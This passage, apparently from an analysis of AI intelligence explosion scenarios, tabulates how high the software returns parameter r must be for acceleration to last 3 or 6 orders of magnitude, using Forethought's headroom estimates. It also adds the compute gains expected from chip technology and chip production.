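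Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes scenarios that need different amounts of headroom: in the "bumpy" scenario, rapid software progress slows after about 3 OOMs, while in the "rapid" scenario it continues for 6 or more. The table assumes that slowing means acceleration has ended. It shows how high r would have to be in the simulation for acceleration to last that long in each scenario, and how likely such an r is in Forethought's range (own arithmetic).

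| Headroom, in OOMs | r needed for 3 OOMs of acceleration | Chance | r needed for 6 OOMs of acceleration | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.33 | 45% | 2 | 27% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 40% | 3 | 8% |

Losing 3 OOMs of headroom hardly affects the first scenario but makes the second less than a third as likely.

Software is also only one source of progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better chip technology could add about 6 OOMs of effective compute, and that building more chips could add about 5 with energy captured on Earth. With 12 OOMs from software, the total is about 23. If overlap removed 3 OOMs from the software total, about 20 would remain, but a larger share of the progress would depend on new chip designs and factories, which take months or years longer than new software.
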